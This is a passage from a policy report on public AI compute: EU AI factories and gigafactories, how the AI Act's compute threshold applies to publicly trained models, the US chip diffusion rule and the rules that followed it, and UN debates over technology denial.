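A single factory can be small. Centrum.cz's *Ostrava bude mít další superpočítač. Pomůže testovat pokročilé modely AI* reports that the Czech factory in Ostrava will cost about €40 million, half of it from the Union, and will have about 300 advanced chips. Half the machine's time will go to scientific projects from across the Union and half to Czech researchers and companies. The factory officially opened in May 2026, but its new supercomputer was not due to be bought until the following year. The figure of 19 AI factories therefore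 counts service centres, some of which do not yet have their chips.

### The gigafactories

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025. An informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and the formal tender, which has two lots, opened on 30 July 2026.

| | Medium lot | Large lot |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to four | Up to three |
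| EU money per project, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Chips in phase one, relative to Europe's most powerful AI factory | At least as many | Up to twice as many |
| Chips in phase two | Three times as many | At least four times as many |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

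The German research ministry says each planned site will have more than 100,000 AI chips. That is true only of the large lot, and only in its second phase. JUPITER in Germany, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 chips, and four times that is about 96,000.

The planned budget for the AI gigafactories is up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. The Union would provide half of the public money, but Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only €1 billion of that half is committed. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for the years after 2027, which governments have not agreed on. The second phase, which includes most of the chips, relies on that money.

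The Union also won't pay to build the sites. It will commit to buying computing time once they are running, worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and member states must at least match that amount. In return, public authorities get a guaranteed share of the time for users such as universities and start-ups. The operators have to finance everything in advance and sell the remaining capacity, which may go to American cloud companies.

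Selling the compute may be difficult. Industry sources in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* doubt that many European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They complain that the tender requires an even split between training and running models, while they estimate current demand at about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent running. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several prospective consortia but describes Deutsche Telekom as wary of the economics.

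Bids were first due on 12 November. In October the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December because they had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The organisers later extended the deadline for the large lot to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. The Commission still planned to choose winners in early 2027, and the sites would open within 18 months of the contracts being signed.

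### One package or two policies

The threshold and the public machines have different origins. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law, and negotiators added the compute threshold in late 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a political issue. EuroHPC dates from 2018 and at first served mainly scientific computing. In 2024 the Union gave it the task of running AI factories, under a separate regulation. The gigafactories got their own legal framework in early 2026.

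The stated aims also differ. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights across the single market, while von der Leyen promoted the gigafactories by saying that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". Governments could drop either policy without changing the other. In 2026 they amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left the threshold unchanged.

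The two policies have since become somewhat more connected. Virkkunen is in charge of both. The Commission says that technology from the gigafactories will meet European standards on safety, security and ethics, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). Public compute has thus become a way to reward developers who follow the rules. But developers who accept the duties above 10^25 FLOP get no compute in return, so the link is much looser than it would be in a hybrid package.

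### What open-source groups, companies and critics said

Open-source organisations objected to parts of the Act but also asked for public compute. In a joint paper in July 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future supported regulation but asked for proportionate requirements for open developers. A few months earlier LAION, a German non-profit that compiles open training data, had petitioned for a publicly funded international facility with at least 100,000 AI chips. It argued that open researchers needed the facility partly to study the safety of large models. The gigafactories may eventually reach that size, but private operators will run them and sell most of the computing time.

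Companies and governments that wanted European champions resisted the rules more strongly. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of binding duties, a position close to that of the French start-up Mistral. In July 2025 Mistral joined more than 40 companies, including Airbus and ASML, in a letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, and Mistral agreed to sign the voluntary code that helps providers show compliance. Von der Leyen had announced the gigafactories five months before the letter, so the promise of public compute does not seem to have reduced the companies' opposition.

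The civil society group Open Future, which campaigns for digital public goods, argues that the companies able to fill sites as large as the gigafactories will probably include the American firms on which Europe wants to depend less. It also doubts that Europe needs infrastructure of this kind and scale. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will also be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them.

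Academics see some of the same problems in public compute generally. Marciniak wants governments to judge subsidies for private infrastructure by total investment and also by what the money adds, who benefits locally and who bears the financial risk. The gigafactories do fairly well on risk, because the public pays only for time on finished machines. Garrido-Merchán counts EuroHPC as pooled public compute, but it falls short of the commons he proposes because most users can apply for time but do not help make the rules.

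### When a public machine trains a model above the threshold

A rough formula gives the compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training adjusts the model. The formula gives these estimates for three European models from public supercomputers:

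| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

BLOOM came from the BigScience workshop, and universities led the work on the other two. Apertus was built in Switzerland, outside the Union, but it shows that a public project can reach more than half of the European compute threshold.

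The next candidate is a model from a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn with the German research organisation Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft as its partner (Petryszyn, 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). In June 2026 the Commission chose the consortium as the winner of a competition to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. The winner had to commit to complying with the AI Act, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*.

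Accounts of the award give no FLOP figure. If EuroHPC's machines together equal about 39,000 H100s (JUPITER's 24,000 chips plus a guess of 15,000 for the rest), 2.5 per cent of that capacity, running at 30 per cent of peak, would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is just under the threshold, though new EuroHPC machines could push the total over it. The consortium will also need part of its allowance for experiments, and it is unclear how much of that compute would count towards the threshold.

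The model's total size does not determine its training compute, because EUROPA plans a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. With 15 trillion tokens of training data, the model would cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if more than about 110 billion of its parameters were active at a time. Domyn could stay below the threshold by choosing a smaller active part. The threshold gives it a reason to do so, although the Commission is paying for a model that can compete with the world's best.

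If the model crossed the threshold, the duties would fall on whoever released it, and EuroHPC would not become the provider by lending its machines. The Commission's guidelines usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider, which here would be Domyn. Domyn would have to notify the AI Office, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if it published the weights. It would also have to secure the hardware during training, which would require help from EuroHPC and the host centres because they control the machines and share them among many users.

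Domyn could contest the presumption and might succeed. By late 2026 the largest known training runs used many times more than 10^25 FLOP, so the consortium could argue that its model's capabilities fall well short of those of the most advanced models. That argument would be awkward because Virkkunen has promoted the project as proof that Europe "can match the best".

A university would be in a similar position if it released such a model. The Act excludes models that serve only scientific research, but the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as putting it on the market. An open release could therefore bring a university under the full duties, depending partly on whether the release was part of a commercial activity. An exemption like the one in New York's original RAISE Act would protect universities more clearly.

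On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative, a planned non-profit laboratory with Commission support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the countries are considering giving it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. If the chips were H100s running at 30 per cent of peak, one year's hours would provide about 10^26 FLOP, and a project that used a tenth of them would cross the European threshold. The countries have not said which machines would supply the time or whether researchers could combine enough chips for a single large run.

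The laboratory's founders want to practise open science but have not chosen licences for its models. If the laboratory released a model above the threshold, it would be the provider, and its shareholder would be a consortium of the member states. The AI Office would then have to supervise a project that the rest of the Commission supports. The scientific panel can issue independent warnings, but the Commission would still decide whether the model's risks were acceptable.

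## The US rule that set chip quotas by country

In January 2025, in President Joe Biden's last week in office, the US government published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, continued to shut out China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and gave each of the remaining countries the same quota. Small purchases did not count towards the quotas, so the rule was a hybrid package at the scale of countries, rationing large clusters and leaving small ones alone. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

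### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had already extended its chip restrictions beyond China in 2023. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a worldwide licence requirement, but how easily a buyer could get a licence, or do without one, depended on the country.

The exempt allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies headquartered there could buy chips without a licence if they promised not to pass them on to outsiders. The Bureau chose countries whose governments already worked to stop chips from reaching China and whose companies would use AI in ways that served American interests.

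Embargoed countries could expect to be refused chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list was based on arms embargoes, not on any assessment of AI, so it also included Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

More than 120 countries fell in between, according to PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*. This middle group included India, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf states, most of Africa and Latin America, and the other 17 members of the European Union.

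### The quotas in H100s

The Bureau measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 990 × 16, or 16,000, TPP. The limits below come from the legal text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
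|---|---|---|
| Quota for a middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 99,000 |
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Trusted national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Trusted national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 317,000 |

Each country's quota covered all three years combined, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota, and would refuse them after that. A full quota was about a third of one per cent of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

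Every country in the middle group had the same quota regardless of population, so India could buy one H100 for every 29,000 people and Luxembourg could buy one for every 14.

### Trusted data centres

Companies could avoid the quotas by becoming "validated end users". One form of this status, "universal", was for companies from the United States and the exempt allies. They could build data centres in any country not under an embargo, as long as they kept no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

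These chips did not count against the host country's quota, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms. Seven per cent of Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents is 350,000, seven times the host country's quota. A middle-group country could therefore host far more compute than its own companies could buy, as long as an American company owned the chips. Khalid's objection to hosting foreign data centres applies to this arrangement.

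Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, one country at a time, if their government had an arrangement with Washington. They had to meet the US government's security standard for its own sensitive cloud systems, vet their staff, and remove Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Twice a year they had to send the Bureau an inventory of their chips and a list of their customers. In return they could install up to 317,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. But all trusted operators needed permission to train the most advanced closed models in a middle-group country or for a company based in one.

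### What the small-order allowance could buy

Each owner outside the embargoed countries could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The consultancy ML Strategies notes that these orders did not count against the national quota. A university in Warsaw, for example, could have bought 1,000 H100s, which total 16 million TPP, well under the yearly allowance of 26.9 million. The university would have signed a short certificate, and the seller would have notified the Bureau before shipping, as required for any shipment of 200 H100s or more.

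At their 2022 price, the chips would have cost about $34 million, so most universities would have run out of money long before they reached the limit. A university that used its full allowance, running the chips at 30 per cent of peak, could have trained a model the size of Switzerland's Apertus 70B in about five months. A model the size of GPT-4 would have taken 16 months, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken more than six years. The university could also have bought another 1,700 chips the following year.

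A start-up in Warsaw would more likely have rented its chips, and the allowance applied to the chips' owner. A Polish cloud company could get 1,700 chips a year to serve all its customers, the same number the university could get for itself. To get more, it needed trusted status or licences that counted against Poland's quota. Start-ups would have had enough compute only if some cloud company, perhaps an American one, had obtained more chips than the allowance covered.

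The allowance was far too small for a national programme. One owner would have needed more than 14 years to assemble a machine with 24,000 chips, like Germany's JUPITER, under it. Buying the chips under a licence instead would have used almost half of Poland's quota and left every other large buyer to share the rest until the end of 2027. A ministry could not have bought chips under the allowance and handed them out to universities, because the allowance did not cover transfers within a country. Institutions with the same ultimate owner also had to share one allowance, which could have been a problem for state universities.

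The exemption for small purchases did not apply in countries the Bureau had already excluded, so no university in Kinshasa or Port-au-Prince could use it. Elsewhere, small buyers were free to buy chips if they could afford them, but the exemption came with no money or machines. NAIRR and the European AI factories offer much more.

### Closed and open models

The diffusion rule was the first US export control on model weights. It required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was a company from outside the allied countries. Allied companies could store such weights in the middle group of countries if they met security standards.

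Open-weight models needed no licence, however much compute went into training them. A closed model was also exempt if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Customers everywhere could still use closed models over the internet.

Open-source developers had feared that SB 1047 would stop companies from publishing weights. The diffusion rule instead made publishing the easier option. A laboratory in India needed permission to train a model above 10^26 FLOP on a trusted operator's chips if it planned to keep the weights private, but apparently not if it planned to publish them.

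### The objections

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day the Bureau announced it. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called it misguided, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, and said it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The last complaint was weak, because a separate exemption covered chips not designed for data centres. Nvidia also stood to lose sales under the rule. But the rule was complicated, and the Bureau had not asked for public comments before issuing it.

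The European Commission objected that the rule divided the Union. Henna Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about limits on some member states, and that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Czech AI factory in Ostrava, with its 300 chips, would have fit easily within the small-order allowance. But a gigafactory in Poland with 100,000 chips would have needed twice the country's quota unless a trusted operator ran it, while one in Germany would have had no limit.

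Poland's government protested that it was a close NATO ally. Switzerland sought talks with Washington. Its supercomputer, Alps, predates 2025 and would not have counted against its quota, but a much larger successor would have. Indian officials also raised the matter with Washington. India's obvious grievance was the uniform quota, which its plans for subsidised national compute made more pressing. Malaysia and the Gulf states had the most to lose in the short term because they were building large data centres for foreign customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-group countries would worry about their supply and turn to Chinese companies.

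Some of these complaints are part of a wider argument in the United Nations about "technology denial", the claim that security controls keep poorer countries from acquiring technology. But many of the most vocal critics were rich countries. Few poorer countries were likely to need close to 49,000 H100s by 2027, so the price of the chips would have mattered more to them than the quota.

### The authors' defence

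The Bureau said that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, so controls on China alone would not work. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates make this plausible. The Bureau worried even more about model weights, because thieves can copy them anywhere instantly. It also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models, including help with biological weapons, before the largest clusters and the best weights spread around the world.

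The Bureau of Industry and Security did not accept that the rule kept the benefits of AI from other countries. It wrote that AI could help with the United Nations development goals, and said in a press statement that AI could not reach its full potential without allies and partners. It argued that buyers in the middle group could still develop any model "short of the frontier" and could earn a larger share by improving their security. The claim about models was fair for 2025, since a single cluster using a country's whole quota could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days. In practice, though, many buyers would have shared the quota, and frontier training runs were growing. A run the size of Grok 4's would have taken the same cluster more than a year.

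The uniform quota is the hardest part of the rule to defend. Smuggling justifies examining buyers in places where chips go missing, but it doesn't justify giving Switzerland the same limit as Malaysia, or India the same limit as Luxembourg. The Bureau called the quotas a default and hoped companies would avoid them by seeking trusted status. That left the outcome to negotiation with Washington, which many governments disliked.

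### The withdrawal and the deals that followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025 (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. It promised a replacement and did not enforce the old rule in the meantime (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025). It also issued guidance asking companies to check their customers more carefully (Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, 2025).

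This left the older controls in place. Until November 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies from China and the other embargoed countries wherever they operated (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). India, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and most of Africa and Latin America were not among these countries and faced no quota.

The diffusion rule had set quotas for the Gulf states, which got chips through bilateral deals after it was withdrawn. Trump toured the region the week of the withdrawal and announced large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting conditions. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an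 H100, so each company could buy more than the rule's quota for its entire country. Under the rule, though, each could have applied for trusted status, which would have allowed about 99,000 H100-equivalents by that November.

Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule that would have brought back some of the old structure. Small purchases would have received a light review, while the largest would have required security promises from the buyer's government and investment in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within weeks.

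The administration has also tried to promote exports through the American AI Exports Program. Groups of US companies could propose packages of chips, models and software for foreign buyers between April and June 2026, according to the Federal Register. Approved groups get faster licence reviews and priority for federal credit (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The packages must meet conditions on cybersecurity, American content and links to countries of concern, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Foreign governments that take part get help with financing but have to buy American systems throughout.

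The Bureau of Industry and Security also eased its policy toward China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, but not for chips going to Haiti or South Sudan. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that the recipient has adequate security, according to the Federal Register.

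### The rule of November 2026

The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the trusted data-centre scheme and the small-order allowance.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from an embargoed country, counting linked sites together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. At 30 per cent of peak, 750 H100s perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly more than Apertus needed. A company in Kinshasa can therefore still rent a useful amount of compute abroad, but cannot expect to buy the chips.

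The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applications get a case-by-case review that takes into account how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with the Bureau, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The United Arab Emirates has its own exception for transactions that involve only companies Washington has already approved.

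| Buyers in | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Poland, Switzerland | National quota | No licence | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | National quota | No licence | Licence, unless the recipient is American |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | National quota | Licence, with large approvals for chosen companies | Licence, with an exception for approved companies in the Emirates |
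| China | Refusal | Case-by-case review for some chips from January 2026 | The same, with new limits on renting abroad |
| Haiti, South Sudan | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal, but small rentals abroad remain possible |

India, Poland and Switzerland gained the most from the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, since their buyers now face neither a quota nor a licence. The five countries added in November 2026 lost this benefit after 18 months. Large companies there can apply for licences, and American cloud companies can keep building, but the change is harder on small buyers. Under the diffusion rule, a Brazilian university could have bought 1,700 H100s a year with a signed certificate. That small-order allowance is gone, so the university apparently now needs a licence to buy a single server with eight H100s.

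## The charge of technology denial in United Nations debates

American export controls bar a university in Kinshasa from buying advanced chips and require a Brazilian one to apply for a licence. The stated reason in both cases is security. Many governments call this technology denial, a charge that diplomats first made over nuclear exports and that now influences much of what United Nations members say about AI. The term covers several different complaints, most of which would remain even if every restriction on compute were lifted.

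### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire one and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI commits members to negotiate towards disarmament.

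India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members set its guidelines by consensus, and countries that only buy nuclear technology have no say in them.

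Many developing countries argue that the suppliers and the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. Some countries that accepted inspections still could not buy uranium enrichment technology. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade. India had tested bombs and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it gained access that other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get. Disarmament has also fallen far short of what critics expected. Nine countries hold 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles, according to figures in Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026), and Russia and the United States have more than four-fifths of them.

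The suppliers reply that the Article IV right depends on keeping the promise not to build weapons, and that a plant which enriches reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for a bomb. India's test showed that the danger was real, and Pakistan's programme later relied on centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands. Nuclear stockpiles have also fallen a long way since the 1980s. The critics have a stronger case when they complain of unequal treatment, as with India's exemption, than when they count every refusal as a broken promise.

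Countries argued over technology denial in computing long before they argued over it in AI. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, partly because it feared weapons designers would use it, and offered a weaker one for weather forecasting. India started its own programme and finished the first of its PARAM machines in 1991. Indian officials still cite the episode when they speak of "technology denial regimes". China took the complaint to the General Assembly in December 2021, and the Assembly adopted a resolution noting with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted. The United States and most of its allies voted against it.

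### How far the comparison with compute goes

Compute shares the features of nuclear technology that make controls possible. Advanced chips are physical, countable and made by very few suppliers, and the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. The supplying countries decide on controls outside any body where the buying countries have a vote. The American rule that set chip quotas by country sorted countries outside its list of trusted allies into two lower classes. Some buyers also pass chips on, if Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling into China are roughly right.

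But no treaty covers compute. No country has agreed to give up frontier AI in exchange for chips, so a country that cannot buy them has no equivalent of Article IV to invoke. It has also received nothing in return for going without, because the restrictions were imposed without its agreement. Advocates of international limits on AI are sometimes surprised that the nuclear precedent makes governments wary, but many diplomats see it as a bargain in which their side made concessions first.

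Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart for chips than for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same chip can train a frontier model or read X-rays. The two uses differ in how many chips work together and for how long, so inspectors would have to use a threshold in FLOP the way nuclear inspectors use enrichment levels.

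A country can also use AI that runs on chips elsewhere, much as a country without reactors can import electricity. Refusing a country chips therefore denies it less AI than it seems to, but leaves it dependent on a provider who can cut it off. The International Atomic Energy Agency addressed a similar worry by opening a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, so that countries could count on a supply without enriching uranium themselves. Some developing countries distrusted such schemes from the start because they feared that an assured supply would become a reason to deny them the right to enrich. An offer of guaranteed access to AI models will probably meet the same suspicion.

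Nuclear power plants operate in only about 30 countries, whereas nearly every government expects to need AI, so refusing chips could do much wider damage than refusing nuclear technology. The damage may not last as long, though, because as algorithms improve, a country that cannot buy this year's chips may soon reach this year's abilities on older ones.

All this concerns export controls, which treat buyers differently depending on their country. A cap on training runs that applied to everyone would be closer to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids nuclear explosions by all states, including those that have weapons. India still refused to sign, objecting among other things that countries with long test records could go on improving their weapons by computer simulation. The equivalent objection to an AI cap would be that it lets companies keep the models they have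 already trained, and any treaty to cap training compute would have to answer it.

### What member states promised in 2024

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. Members resolved to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI outside the military and stressed that such standards should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access" to its benefits. With that wording, they answered the charge of technology denial in advance. Ten months later the administration that had drafted the resolution published the chip quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security could point to its exemption for small orders, but a diplomat could still cite the quotas as evidence of a double standard.

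China's resolution followed in July 2024, again by consensus and with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. It dealt with capacity-building, the UN's term for training, equipment and institutions. Members called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". That phrase is the closest either resolution comes to addressing chip exports, and it was vague enough for Washington to accept. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to criticise American restrictions aimed at his country.

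In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the UN's Pact for the Future. They committed to building capacity in "high-performance computing and related skills" in developing countries and to widening access to open models, open training data and compute. They also agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. They asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options" but did not decide who would pay for any compute.

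The commitments in the 2024 texts are voluntary. They give no one a right to compute that a supplier could violate, and they do not restrict compute. Members thus agreed on both parts of the problem, sharing compute and restricting it, without binding themselves to either. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, is binding law, and countries have argued for half a century about whether the suppliers obeyed it.

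### A fund to "put a floor under the AI divide"

An advisory body appointed by Guterres proposed a global fund in *Governing AI for Humanity*, published days before the Compact. Its experts reported that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", but the experts did not promise that poorer countries would catch up. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or computing time, and an independent board would distribute it. Part would go to shared machines where developers from countries without enough capacity could train and adapt models.

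In his July 2025 report on financing, Guterres set an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion for compute, data, skills and national planning. He was still asking for the money at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he said that $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. Eleven American companies pledged nearly as much in credits and tools to US science that October.

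At the 2022 price, $3 billion would buy about 88,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The same money would pay for five or six training runs of 10^26 FLOP on chips rented at $5.60 an hour each. An equal split among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' coalition at the UN, would give each about $22 million, enough for roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 70 per cent of the compute used to train Switzerland's Apertus 70B, and less than half the European threshold.

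Whether a fund clashed with a compute threshold would depend on how it divided its compute. National shares would stay safely below the threshold. A pooled model for the global South might be a better use of the money, but it would cross the threshold, and the fund would then need its own safety regime. The GAVI-style buyers' club that Fabro Steibel proposed at the Internet Governance Forum would fall between these two approaches, because one body would buy for all the members but then divide the compute among them.

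Other proposals are vaguer about compute. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would set up a Global AI Hub. International organisations, development banks, companies and universities would work there on climate, health and food security, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Lee said he wanted no country to lose out on AI's "fundamental benefits" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Those benefits could equally mean chips or finished services.

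### The Geneva Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the preceding six months. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. This is some of the best evidence that the disagreement is about priorities. It does not show that the global South opposes safety, because the governments included those of rich countries, and a government that ranks safety second may still want a great deal of it.

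There is little public record of what governments said about compute. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Guterres called for greater access for the billions of people AI has not reached, and that delegates spoke of closing the digital divide and cooperating on technology. The reports from Geneva mention no government that pledged chips, computing time or money for the fund.

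Two coalitions outside government, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made more specific demands. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they asked the Dialogue to "invest in the development of global public compute". They also wanted an end to what they call AI extractivism, in which poorer regions supply the cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water while a few American and Chinese corporations take the profits. They say those corporations hold over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds a similar share, 90 per cent of computing performance, in the two countries, but its dataset counts machines by location and includes those of governments.

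The two coalitions' most interesting demand for compute policy borrows from climate law. Under "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle in the 1992 climate convention, all countries share a duty, but those that did most to cause the problem do most about it. Applied to AI, the principle would put the heaviest duties on the countries and companies with the most compute, which a high compute threshold already roughly does. The coalitions do not ask for a cap on compute, and they are hostile to the present order for reasons unrelated to extreme risk. But a cap that bound only the largest developers would fit the principle better than export controls do.

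As for what was agreed, the meeting produced no binding commitments and no new money. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the result as a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Countries would link existing initiatives, make their technical rules compatible and develop shared safety baselines. The think tank thinks this could strengthen their collective position but could not counter American and Chinese dominance. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was blunter that week about what the UN can do. Someone on stage asked how it could give the global South more than "a performative seat at the table", and she answered that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

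### The Scientific Panel and the concentration of power

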